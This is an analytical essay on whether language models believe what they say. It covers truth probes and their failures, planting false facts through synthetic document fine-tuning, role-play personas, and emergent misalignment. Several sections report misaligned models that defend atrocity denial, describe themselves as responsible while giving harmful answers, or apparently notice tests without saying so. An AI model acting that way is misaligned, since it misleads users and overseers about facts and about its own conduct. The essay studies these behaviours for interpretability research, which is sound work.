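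The two-number model shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the first number is positive for true statements, while the second is positive for true statements without a "not" and negative for true statements with one. The true statement "Paris is not in Japan" might give (1, −2). The probe fitted earlier scores it 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and classifies it as false. The false statement "Paris is not in France" might give (−1, 2), which scores 6, so the probe classifies it as true.

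Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in the training statements, such as being widely believed. A probe for widespread belief would do well on statements about capital cities but would misclassify as true the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

They also tried CCS on simple statements and their negations. The linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, about as good as the top row of the table, but were right only 53 to 56 percent of the time. They also pointed out that the second term of the loss pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 regardless of the model's own degree of belief, so a probe would always lower its loss by moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01.

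Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have a low loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an odd number of words, a probe could give x+ a 1 and x− a 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

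Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. Next they replaced the random word with the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert everyone agrees with. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

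In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her answer to the question. On the texts where her outlook mattered, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her view. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. A probe applied to the Moon claims could similarly predict the opinion of a conspiracy-minded user, or of a character the model is playing, and we couldn't tell from the loss.

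*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by removing prominent distracting features from the activations before the search. The paper acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made similar predictions to a standard statistical technique that finds only the direction in which the data vary most. The consistency requirement, which was supposed to single out truth, may therefore have had little effect on what CCS found.

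### Truth directions in newer work

Later researchers found a way to avoid the failure on negations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that work in 2024 located truth in two dimensions instead of one, much as in the two-number example. If the training statements in that example include equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The probe then gives the second number no weight and classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly. The same paper cites a 2025 finding that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, and that probes fitted on plain factual statements also work on questions about a passage in the prompt.

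The most favourable recent results come from Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). They fitted linear probes to a model's main activations and to the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They judged the probes by the four criteria for belief-like representations in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. In large models the probes separated true from false statements well, and probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly good for single heads.

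Other work suggests that such directions generalize less widely. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer. Directions for factual statements appeared in earlier layers than directions for statements that require reasoning, and the probes' performance varied with the difficulty of the task. Even a simple instruction to judge whether the statement was correct changed the direction and how well the probe generalized.

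These findings fit with Mendozza and Søgaard's if varied training data average out such differences. But they mean that a probe that works on capital cities may fail on conspiracy claims, and that its failure at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks the distinction. Before using a probe on the Moon claims, researchers would have to check it on similar material with known answers, such as true and false claims about real government cover-ups.

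Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false to a model, such as a claim about a town that someone has just invented. Tests on 16 open models found a signal for such statements that was distinct from those for truth and falsehood. A probe with only two labels still has to place them somewhere on its scale. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used "true", "false" and "neither" cases, and found that readings from activations rarely obeyed the laws of probability exactly. It concludes that coherence should be treated as a matter of degree, which makes sense for systems that nobody trained to keep their probabilities consistent.

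### Falsehood and impossibility

Both Moon claims are false. Either could have been true, but not both together. A probe for truth may not detect this difference.

An exploratory experiment in August 2026 examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for signs of what it takes to be true. The material included 15 topics, each with a true statement, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical sentence and an impossible one. If the topic were the Moon, the improbable claim might be that a tourist will land there tomorrow, the nonsensical sentence that the Moon is allergic to Tuesday, and the impossible one that the Moon is larger than itself.

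In its answers, the model labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods as contradictions, but its activations differed between ordinary falsehoods and impossible statements. The experiment measured how well probes separated two groups of statements using the AUC, which is the concordance index for pairs with one statement from each group, so guessing again gives 0.5. A truth probe scored 0.93 at separating impossible statements from true ones, but 0.20 at separating impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe usually rated the impossible statement as *truer* than the ordinary falsehood. A second probe, fitted to detect impossibility, perfectly separated the two kinds of falsehood on topics left out of the fitting.

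So in this model, impossibility doesn't appear to be an extreme degree of falsehood. But the impossibility direction partly overlapped with the one for nonsense, and all these results come from one small model. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study that compared internal states for commonplace, improbable and impossible events in several open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and concluded that models distinguish these categories at a basic level.

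Researchers could use an impossibility probe to test whether a model represents the conflict between two claims. They would apply it to a sentence that combines the hoax and the structures, and to one that combines two false but compatible accusations against NASA. A higher reading for the first sentence would suggest that the model has the information needed to detect the contradiction. If the model still agreed with each claim separately, the most likely reason would be that it never processed the two together.

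### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's answers. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100 percent accuracy at layer 32 of 41, and a statistical test ruled out chance. But the tasks also differed in format, which fully explained the probes' success. The model's reasoning didn't vary with the type of task, and when the researchers interfered with the activations, they found no link between the pattern the probes detected and the reasoning.

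A model's activations can also contain relevant information that doesn't determine what the model does. A forum post, *Abstention geometry*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to decline to answer. A probe on that model might correctly identify a question as unanswerable even when the model answers it.

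To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activations h while the model is processing the text:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the size and sign of the push. They can also remove the feature. In the two-number example with the corrected probe, this means setting the first number to 0 and leaving the second alone. Or they can replace the activations for one statement with those recorded for another. If the model uses the feature as information about truth, pushing "Paris is in France" towards the false side should make it less likely to answer that Paris is in France.

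Mendozza and Søgaard report that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. *How Context Shapes Truth* cites a 2023 study in which shifting activations along a "truthful" direction made models' answers more accurate. Such results are much better evidence than an accurate probe alone.

Steering may still change something other than a view about the facts. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the steering push with random pushes of the same size. Steering may also affect how readily the model says "yes", which researchers can detect by reversing the questions. If a push makes the model treat the Moon landing as false, its answers to related questions, such as how many people have walked on the Moon, should change too.

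A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may store the same information in several places, so removing one copy might change nothing even if the model relies on that information.

### Readings for two incompatible claims

Suppose a model agrees with the hoax claim and the structures claim in separate conversations, and researchers have a truth probe that passed these checks on similar claims. They record the probe's readings in those conversations.

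| Reading for the hoax claim | Reading for the structures claim | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model represents both claims as false, and its agreement comes from the format, the user or a role |
| High | Low | The model takes one claim to be true and agrees with the other for a different reason |
| High | High | The model takes each claim to be true in its own conversation, or the probe detects something else that the claims share |
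| Middling | Middling | The model is unsure, or has no representation of their truth |

The first row describes the closest a probe could come to detecting insincerity, but the probe's reading and the model's answer would have to differ by a large margin. In older models, most disagreements between the two occurred where either the probe or the answer was uncertain. The probe's reading may also depend on the role the model is playing, which takes separate experiments to establish.

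If a probe assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of two claims that can't both be true, the total is 1.2, which is impossible for a coherent set of beliefs. This is only rough evidence that the model contradicts itself, because the probabilities depend on how the researchers fitted the probe. Even if the probe is calibrated, so that about 60 percent of the statements it scores at 0.6 are true, its scores match the facts in its test set and not necessarily the model's degree of belief.

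The loss that Burns and colleagues used would be unsuitable here, because it would require one of the two claims to be true. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) interprets that loss as a measure of incoherence plus a term that encourages decisive answers, and proposes extending it to larger sets of events and to several probes at once. For the Moon, a suitable set would be the hoax, a landing with structures and a landing without them, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The paper suggests that a model's beliefs, where it has any, may come from internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Several probes that disagreed in a regular way might then reveal more about the model than a forced compromise between them. As before, coherence found by a search that minimises incoherence would not be evidence that the model is coherent.

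None of these readings would reveal a stance towards NASA, because a truth probe measures only whether the model takes a claim to be true. Researchers could fit another probe for hostility to NASA, using flattering and unflattering statements, with true and false examples of each so that the probe didn't simply detect falsehood. The examples could include the embarrassing truth that NASA lost the best recordings of the first moonwalk and the flattering falsehood that it has never lost a spacecraft. But any model that understands an accusation will represent it as hostile, just as a reader who admires NASA would, so the probe would measure the hostility of the sentence rather than the model's own attitude.

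Steering could provide stronger evidence. If a shared distrust produces both answers, pushing the activations along a distrust direction should make the model agree more with both Moon claims and less with praise for NASA, while its answers about shipping companies stay the same. Pushing the other way should reduce agreement with both claims. These results would show that one internal feature can control both answers. To show that the feature produced the original answers, researchers would also need to find it active in those conversations and see the agreement disappear when they remove it.

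### Translating activations into text

A probe tests only for what its designers chose to look for. Anthropic researchers have tried instead to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

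The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model appeared to think a conversation was a test but didn't say so. They confirmed their case studies with other methods, which matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful description. If the tool's description of the Moon answers mentioned suspicion of NASA, the phrase might be there because it helps identify the topic of the conversation, whether or not the model is suspicious of NASA.

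*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work with nearer-term uses in safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading its output reveals less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

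## Do training and role-play change what a model believes or only what it says?

A probe can show what a model represents, but not how the model came to represent it. Researchers who plant a false claim in a model know where the claim came from and can test how widely the model uses it. The model might repeat the claim only when asked about it, or it might rely on the claim in every task where it is relevant.

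### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured "belief depth" by testing whether a model uses a claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, keeps the claim after reflection and under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents known truths.

Researchers trained models on false facts, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model used this claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven or to estimate bakeries' maintenance costs, which depend on oven temperature. To test whether it kept the claim when challenged, they told it that its training had just included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

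Researchers planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes the weights that link a subject to a property, such as cakes to a baking temperature of 350°F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

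Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted and document-trained models both used the planted facts in related tasks, but the prompted models often dropped them when challenged. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an August 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. When told to answer from first principles, the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected it, while the document-trained model repeated that it had passed. Making a document-trained model reason for longer hardly affected such answers.

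An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference, because it classified most of the planted facts as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe, on a smaller Llama model, to distinguish planted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of planted fact | Example | Did document-trained models keep it under challenge? | Could the stricter probe pick it out? |
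|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Usually |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often not | Usually |

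The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a planted fact that the probe can pick out. The generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

### A model that uses a law and also rejects it

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse-cube law instead of the true inverse-square law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. Planted beliefs about gravity also changed models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text stating the inverse-cube law and asked what was false in it, it correctly identified the law.

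The request presupposes that the text contains an error, which may have led the model to look for one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Kansas model, given the same kind of request, objected to a minor detail of the abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. A more likely reason for the difference is that the gravity model had been trained on a vast number of texts containing the inverse-square law before it was trained on the false one, and the new documents didn't erase the original law. A physics problem may bring up the newer law and a request for criticism may bring up the older one, much as Zaller and Feldman's survey respondents answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

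The model relied on each law in a different context, although the two can't both be true, and no attitude towards gravity connects them. It learned one from pre-training and the other from 40,000 documents. A model could similarly accept both the hoax claim and the structures claim because it had absorbed persuasive texts about each. If it had a stance towards NASA, we would also expect it to agree with newly invented accusations that appear in no training text.

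Further training can make a model more likely to rely on a false fact in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then prompted the model with a new false fact in the same tag. The trained model relied on the fact without citing the prompt in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. When challenged, however, the trained model gave up the fact more often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

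Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised some of its scores, but they warn that training a model against a measure of belief depth makes the measure harder to trust. Likewise, if a developer trained a model to avoid contradicting itself, its consistent answers would be weaker evidence of belief.

### Playing Darwin

A prompt can also assign a model a role instead of telling it what is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared two sets of false claims on similar topics. The character would have accepted the "era-believed" claims, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and rejected the "era-false" ones. Because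 both sets are false, any difference in how a model treats them should come from the role.

Some models received only a system prompt or a list of biographical questions and answers. Others went through persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, character training, started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview and also trained the model on self-descriptions in that voice.

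Sturgeon and colleagues compared these models with ones showing emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area makes a model behave harmfully in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used models trained on bad medical advice.

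The researchers ran three tests. The first used a truth probe to score each claim on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The "lift" is how far training raised that score. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the claim into the model's reply, then had the user say that many experts disagree and ask whether the model was sure. In the generalisation test, the user instead asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

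| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning mostly changed what the models said. They answered as the character 98 percent of the time when asked about their identity, but usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without leaving the role. Modesty doesn't explain much of this difference, though a modest Victorian naturalist might defer to experts whatever he believed, because the same models defended 65 percent of claims that people of the era accepted and that are still true.

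The role had some effect, since the models defended only 0.5 percent of the era-false claims. Similarly, with a prompt or persona fine-tuning, the probe scores of era-believed claims fell less than those of era-false claims. A separate probe told the two sets apart with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. The model apparently represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true.

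Character training went further, making the models not only defend the character's false beliefs but also deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The 0.12 in the table isn't strictly comparable with the other lifts because it is the difference between how far era-believed and era-false claims shifted, and comes from an earlier layer. At the layer used for the other two figures, the difference was 0.20.

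The figures in the last row of the table also cover different sets of claims. The 0.28 covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those who committed them. The 56 percent (218 of 390 claims) covers all 13 categories of false claims that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, including simple falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital of Germany". The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, but on Llama the probe scores for simple falsehoods hardly changed. A high rate of defence therefore doesn't show that a model has come to represent a claim as true.

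The misaligned Llama model defended only 35 percent of true statements, so a general tendency to stand by its answers doesn't explain the rate either. Training on wrong medical advice may have made it favor wrong answers regardless of subject.

### Denying atrocities and praising those who committed them

The two categories that rose most are the closest case so far to incompatible claims with a common source. An admirer of a murderous regime might insist both that its massacres never happened and that the victims deserved them. These claims contradict each other, but both defend the regime.

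| Lift for false claims that | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny atrocities | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| praise those who committed them | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| state conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| endorse violence | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| get simple facts wrong | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Sturgeon and colleagues print example claims of denial and of praise, but the two kinds don't clearly contradict each other. One example of denial is the claim that the Holocaust is a story invented after the war. One example of praise is the claim that Hitler achieved a "necessary purification" of Germany. These conflict if "purification" means the killing of Jews, but a reader could take it to mean expulsion. The example about Stalin is the claim that he was justified in eliminating his enemies, which is compatible with any claim about the Holocaust. The example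 about Mao is the claim that his campaigns did no significant harm, which is itself a denial.

The clearest conflict is between the claim that the Holocaust was greatly exaggerated and the claim that it was fabricated, since an event must have happened to be exaggerated. Such conflicts are accidental, because the researchers generated each false claim to contradict a true one, not another false one. For example, the conspiracy claims include a Moon landing staged in a Hollywood studio, but not the conflicting claim that astronauts found structures on the Moon.

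Even with contradictory pairs, category averages couldn't show whether a model believes both claims in a pair. The claim that a massacre never happened and the claim that it was justified might both rise from 0.05 to 0.33, a lift of 0.28 that still leaves each closer to the average falsehood than to the average truth. The same averages could arise if denials of one massacre and praise for the perpetrators of another rose sharply, while no two claims about the same massacre rose together.

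The defence rates also don't show whether a model would defend two contradictory claims, because the claims did not come in contradictory pairs. If they had, a model that defended 56 of 100 claims would have defended both claims in at least six of the 50 pairs, or 12 percent. Even then, because the researchers wrote the claims into the model's replies, defending both would not mean that the model would have asserted either.

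A lift of 0.28 measures how far a score moved, not whether the model accepts the claim. The final score also depends on where it started. After persona fine-tuning, the era-believed claims, which are outdated but plausible theories, scored 0.43 with a lift of only 0.05, which implies that they started at about 0.38. A score of 0.5 is halfway between two averages. It is not a probability, and nothing in the method makes it the point at which a model starts to accept a claim.

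The size of the lift also depends on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each misaligned model because training had changed the direction that best separates true from false. The original model's probe gave larger lifts on Llama, 0.48 for denial and 0.56 for praise. They report these figures only for the two historical categories, so part of each lift could be a general rise that also affected the controls.

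In all three models, the averages shifted towards claims that excuse atrocities. But the shift doesn't look like a general approval of cruelty, because Llama barely moved on the "endorse violence" category, which includes the claim that genocide can be justified against a perceived enemy population.

### Does the misaligned persona describe itself consistently?

If emergent misalignment gives a model a malicious character, the model should presumably describe itself as malicious, unless the character lies. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of bad examples. They then showed each resulting model descriptions of a responsible AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled.

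The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful system in 96 to 100 percent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the responsible one every time. But these models also gave harmful answers. In ten attempts at each question, the security-advice model gave at least one harmful answer to 97 percent of the questions, the legal-advice model to 92 percent and the insecure-code model to 65 percent.

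Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an invented alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to give. When its own answer was harmful, the financial model picked it 99 percent of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own answer only 14 percent of the time when that answer was harmful, but 97 percent when it was harmless. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

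The matching self-descriptions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model playing a malicious assistant can call itself malicious because such a character would. The models that call themselves responsible might be playing a character who lies, or training might have changed their advice without changing how they describe themselves. A preliminary analysis of activations supports the second possibility, because the direction associated with harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with self-assessment.

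Sturgeon and colleagues trained their main misaligned models on bad medical advice, which changed both the models' behaviour and their self-descriptions. They also trained a Qwen 2.5 14B model on insecure code. This model gave misaligned answers to open questions only 1.3 percent of the time, but its scores for denials of atrocities still rose by 0.23. If it describes itself as responsible, as the larger Qwen model did, then these scores can rise without the model adopting a character that calls itself malicious.

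### A changed worldview or an inferred role?

Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on about 7,000 examples either to play Ada Lovelace or to produce emergent misalignment. The misaligned model defended 46 percent of its false claims and the Lovelace model defended 3 percent, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that historical characters are roles the model already contains, so persona training only has to select one, while emergent misalignment changes how the model connects harm, authority and truth.

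Another proposed sign of a new worldview is rotation of the truth direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama, the directions before and after emergent misalignment had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.82 for persona fine-tuning at the same layer. But character training turned the direction further, to 0.40, so rotation alone can't distinguish a new worldview from a deeply trained role.

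The written reasoning of some models supports the idea that they are playing a role. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, examined versions of the company's o3-mini model that had been rewarded in training for insecure code or incorrect advice. In its reasoning, the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT when deciding how to respond. The retrained models sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". This is direct evidence of role-play in those replies, but it doesn't show what produced the harmful replies that named no character.

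Slocum and colleagues found that labelling their training documents as false did little to stop a model from adopting the falsehoods, except the most obvious ones. But when they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false fact was true, the model no longer gave the false answer once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the training changed how the model pretends but not how it ordinarily answers. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because the bad examples contain no instruction to pretend and the harmful behaviour appears without one. If it is a role, the model has inferred the role and plays it without being told to.

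The training may also have damaged the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character, and that their ratings varied more when the same question was repeated in the same role. Such damage could explain erratic answers, but it is less clear why it would raise the scores of atrocity denials so much more than those of false statements about capital cities.

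The evidence so far fits an inferred role at least as well as a changed worldview. The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of open questions, as one would expect if it were playing a character only occasionally. Among claims of the same category, the size of the rise in a claim's probe score also didn't predict whether the model would defend it. The strongest evidence for a changed worldview is the rise in probe scores, but Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

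A better test would leave the false claim out of the conversation. For example, researchers could ask the model to estimate how many Jews lived in Poland in 1950. A model that no longer believed the Holocaust happened should give a far higher figure than the original model. If its estimate stayed the same while it still defended denials that researchers had written into its replies, training would have changed what it says in those conversations but not its beliefs about history.

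## What would make an underlying stance a belief?

Asking a model how many Jews lived in Poland in 1950 tests whether a false claim influences answers that don't mention it. Philosophers disagree about whether belief consists only of this kind of influence, and their disagreement affects what two contradictory replies can show about a model.

Suppose checks have found no sign that a model's answers about the Moon depend on format, wording or the user's apparent opinions. In separate conversations, it agrees with the hoax claim and the structures claim 80 percent of the time each. It also accepts newly invented accusations against NASA and denies that NASA reports its discoveries honestly, but it doesn't criticize shipping companies. When both Moon claims appear in one conversation, it gives one up. The model might believe both stories, or only that NASA deceives the public. It might also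 just be hostile to NASA, whatever it believes.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs are whatever an observer has to attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise that even very simple creatures could have beliefs in this sense, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

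The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Daniel Dennett's view with a woman who boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions form a pattern only if she believes a hurricane may be coming. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a similar example of a software agent, run by a language model, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would connect the agent's many conversations that day or explain how the party came together.

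An observer who attributes belief in both Moon stories to the imagined model can't predict what it will say when asked who walked on the Moon in 1969. An observer who instead attributes the belief that NASA deceives the public can predict the model's new accusations and its denial that NASA is honest. If "agree" means "could well be", this belief also fits the two Moon answers and the model's retreat when shown both claims together. An interpretationist should therefore say that the model believes NASA deceives the public and leave open whether it believes either story.

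Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, thought the assumption of rationality allowed for some contradiction. In his view, isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit with the rest wouldn't really be beliefs, but believers had to be only largely coherent and right about most obvious things. A model that knows thousands of ordinary facts could therefore hold a few contradictory beliefs.

An observer can still usefully attribute contradictory beliefs to a model if they can tell in advance which belief will operate. Suppose the model always follows the hoax story when asked about film footage and the structures story when asked about lunar geology. Attributing both beliefs, each for its own subject, would then predict its answers well. The attribution is useless if the observer has to see an answer before choosing the belief that explains it.

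Two attributions may also predict a model's answers equally well. The model may believe that NASA deceives the public, or it may not believe this but want to damage NASA's reputation. Dennett and Davidson accept that in such cases there may be no fact about which attribution is right. Further behaviour could distinguish them. If the model had to choose radiation data to protect a crew, the first attribution predicts that it would avoid NASA's measurements, while the second gives it no reason to.

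### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists define a belief by what its holder is ready to do, say and feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is anyone with an extravert's tendencies, whatever brain structures produce them. Likewise, someone who believes the Moon landing was faked tends to say so, would be surprised by proof that it happened, and expects supposed Moon rocks to have come from somewhere else.

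Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among these tendencies, so a system without experiences would at best be an in-between case of a believer. For AI, he defines a substitute called belief*, which leaves out consciousness. Belief* has five conditions, and the imagined model would meet them to different degrees for two of its possible beliefs.

| Condition for belief* | "The landing was faked" | "NASA deceives the public" |
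|---|---|---|
| The model says it consistently when asked | Mostly | Probably |
| It often says it when the claim bears on another topic | Untested | Yes, when judging new accusations |
| It rarely denies the claim or its obvious consequences | No, because the structures claim implies a landing | Yes |
| It draws further conclusions from the claim when they matter | Not when it answers about the structures | Yes |
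| These tendencies last unless new evidence appears | No, because it may drop the claim on seeing a rival one | Yes, so far |

Under the third condition, often endorsing both stories counts against belief* in either. A model that accepts the structures claim 80 percent of the time regularly accepts something that rules out the hoax. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns as in-between cases, where "Does it believe this?" has no yes-or-no answer. A good example is the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity, which used the law in physics problems but also identified it as the error in a text. Once researchers have described when the model does each, there is no further fact about what it believes.

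More evidence could still make an in-between case clearer. If the imagined model planned a museum exhibition with no genuine Moon rocks, and dated the first real landing to some later year, it would come closer to believing* the hoax. Schwitzgebel judged that the models he tried in March 2025 often fell short of believing*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, gave first iron and then cobalt in a single answer as the element two places to the right of manganese. He thought it was reasonable to attribute belief* to the models for common knowledge, such as the capital of France. For other cases, he recommended judging whether that description is good enough for the purpose.

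One standard objection to dispositionalism is that people can hide their beliefs. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. Schwitzgebel can count her silent thoughts, and what she would say if it were safe, toward what she believes. Similarly, a model that knows the moon landing happened but denies it to please one user would tell the truth to someone else. But he doesn't count internal structure on its own. If a probe classified the claim that the landing was a hoax as false, but no possible prompt or task led the model to act on that classification, the probe's result would have no bearing on what the model believes, in his view.

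### Representationalism

That internal reading could matter a great deal to a representationalist, who holds that believing something requires a stored representation of it that plays the right role. Jerry Fodor thought these representations were sentences in an inner language. Philosophers describe a sentence that plays the role of a belief as being in a metaphorical "belief box". The mind must be able to recall the sentence, reason from it and use it in making plans.

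Some software agents come unusually close to this picture because they keep written memories. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory file. One file could contain both "The Moon landing was faked" and "Apollo astronauts found structures on the Moon", and the agent might retrieve only one of them for each task. It could then hold contradictory beliefs without comparing them.

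Other representationalists think beliefs are more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence leaves the others as they were. A single map also has trouble showing a contradiction, since it either marks a landing site or doesn't. If the model stored its view of Apollo as a map, it would need two maps to accept both stories. Researchers could test for this by training a model on the claim that the landing was faked and checking whether its answers about Moon rocks and the astronauts' careers also changed without further training.

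An ordinary language model has no memory file to read, so the candidates for its beliefs are patterns in its activations. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have internal representations of the world. They are less sure whether these representations are tied to stable dispositions to act, and don't regard the data as decisive.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

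In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four tests of whether an internal pattern works like belief. The tests apply to a general way of marking claims as true or false, and a pattern can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the pattern to be mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with subjects on which the speaker is probably right, such as whether it is raining, and leaves monetary policy for later. A pattern that is accurate about settled facts can then reveal false beliefs elsewhere, so the falsity of the hoax claim does not rule out that the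 model believes it.

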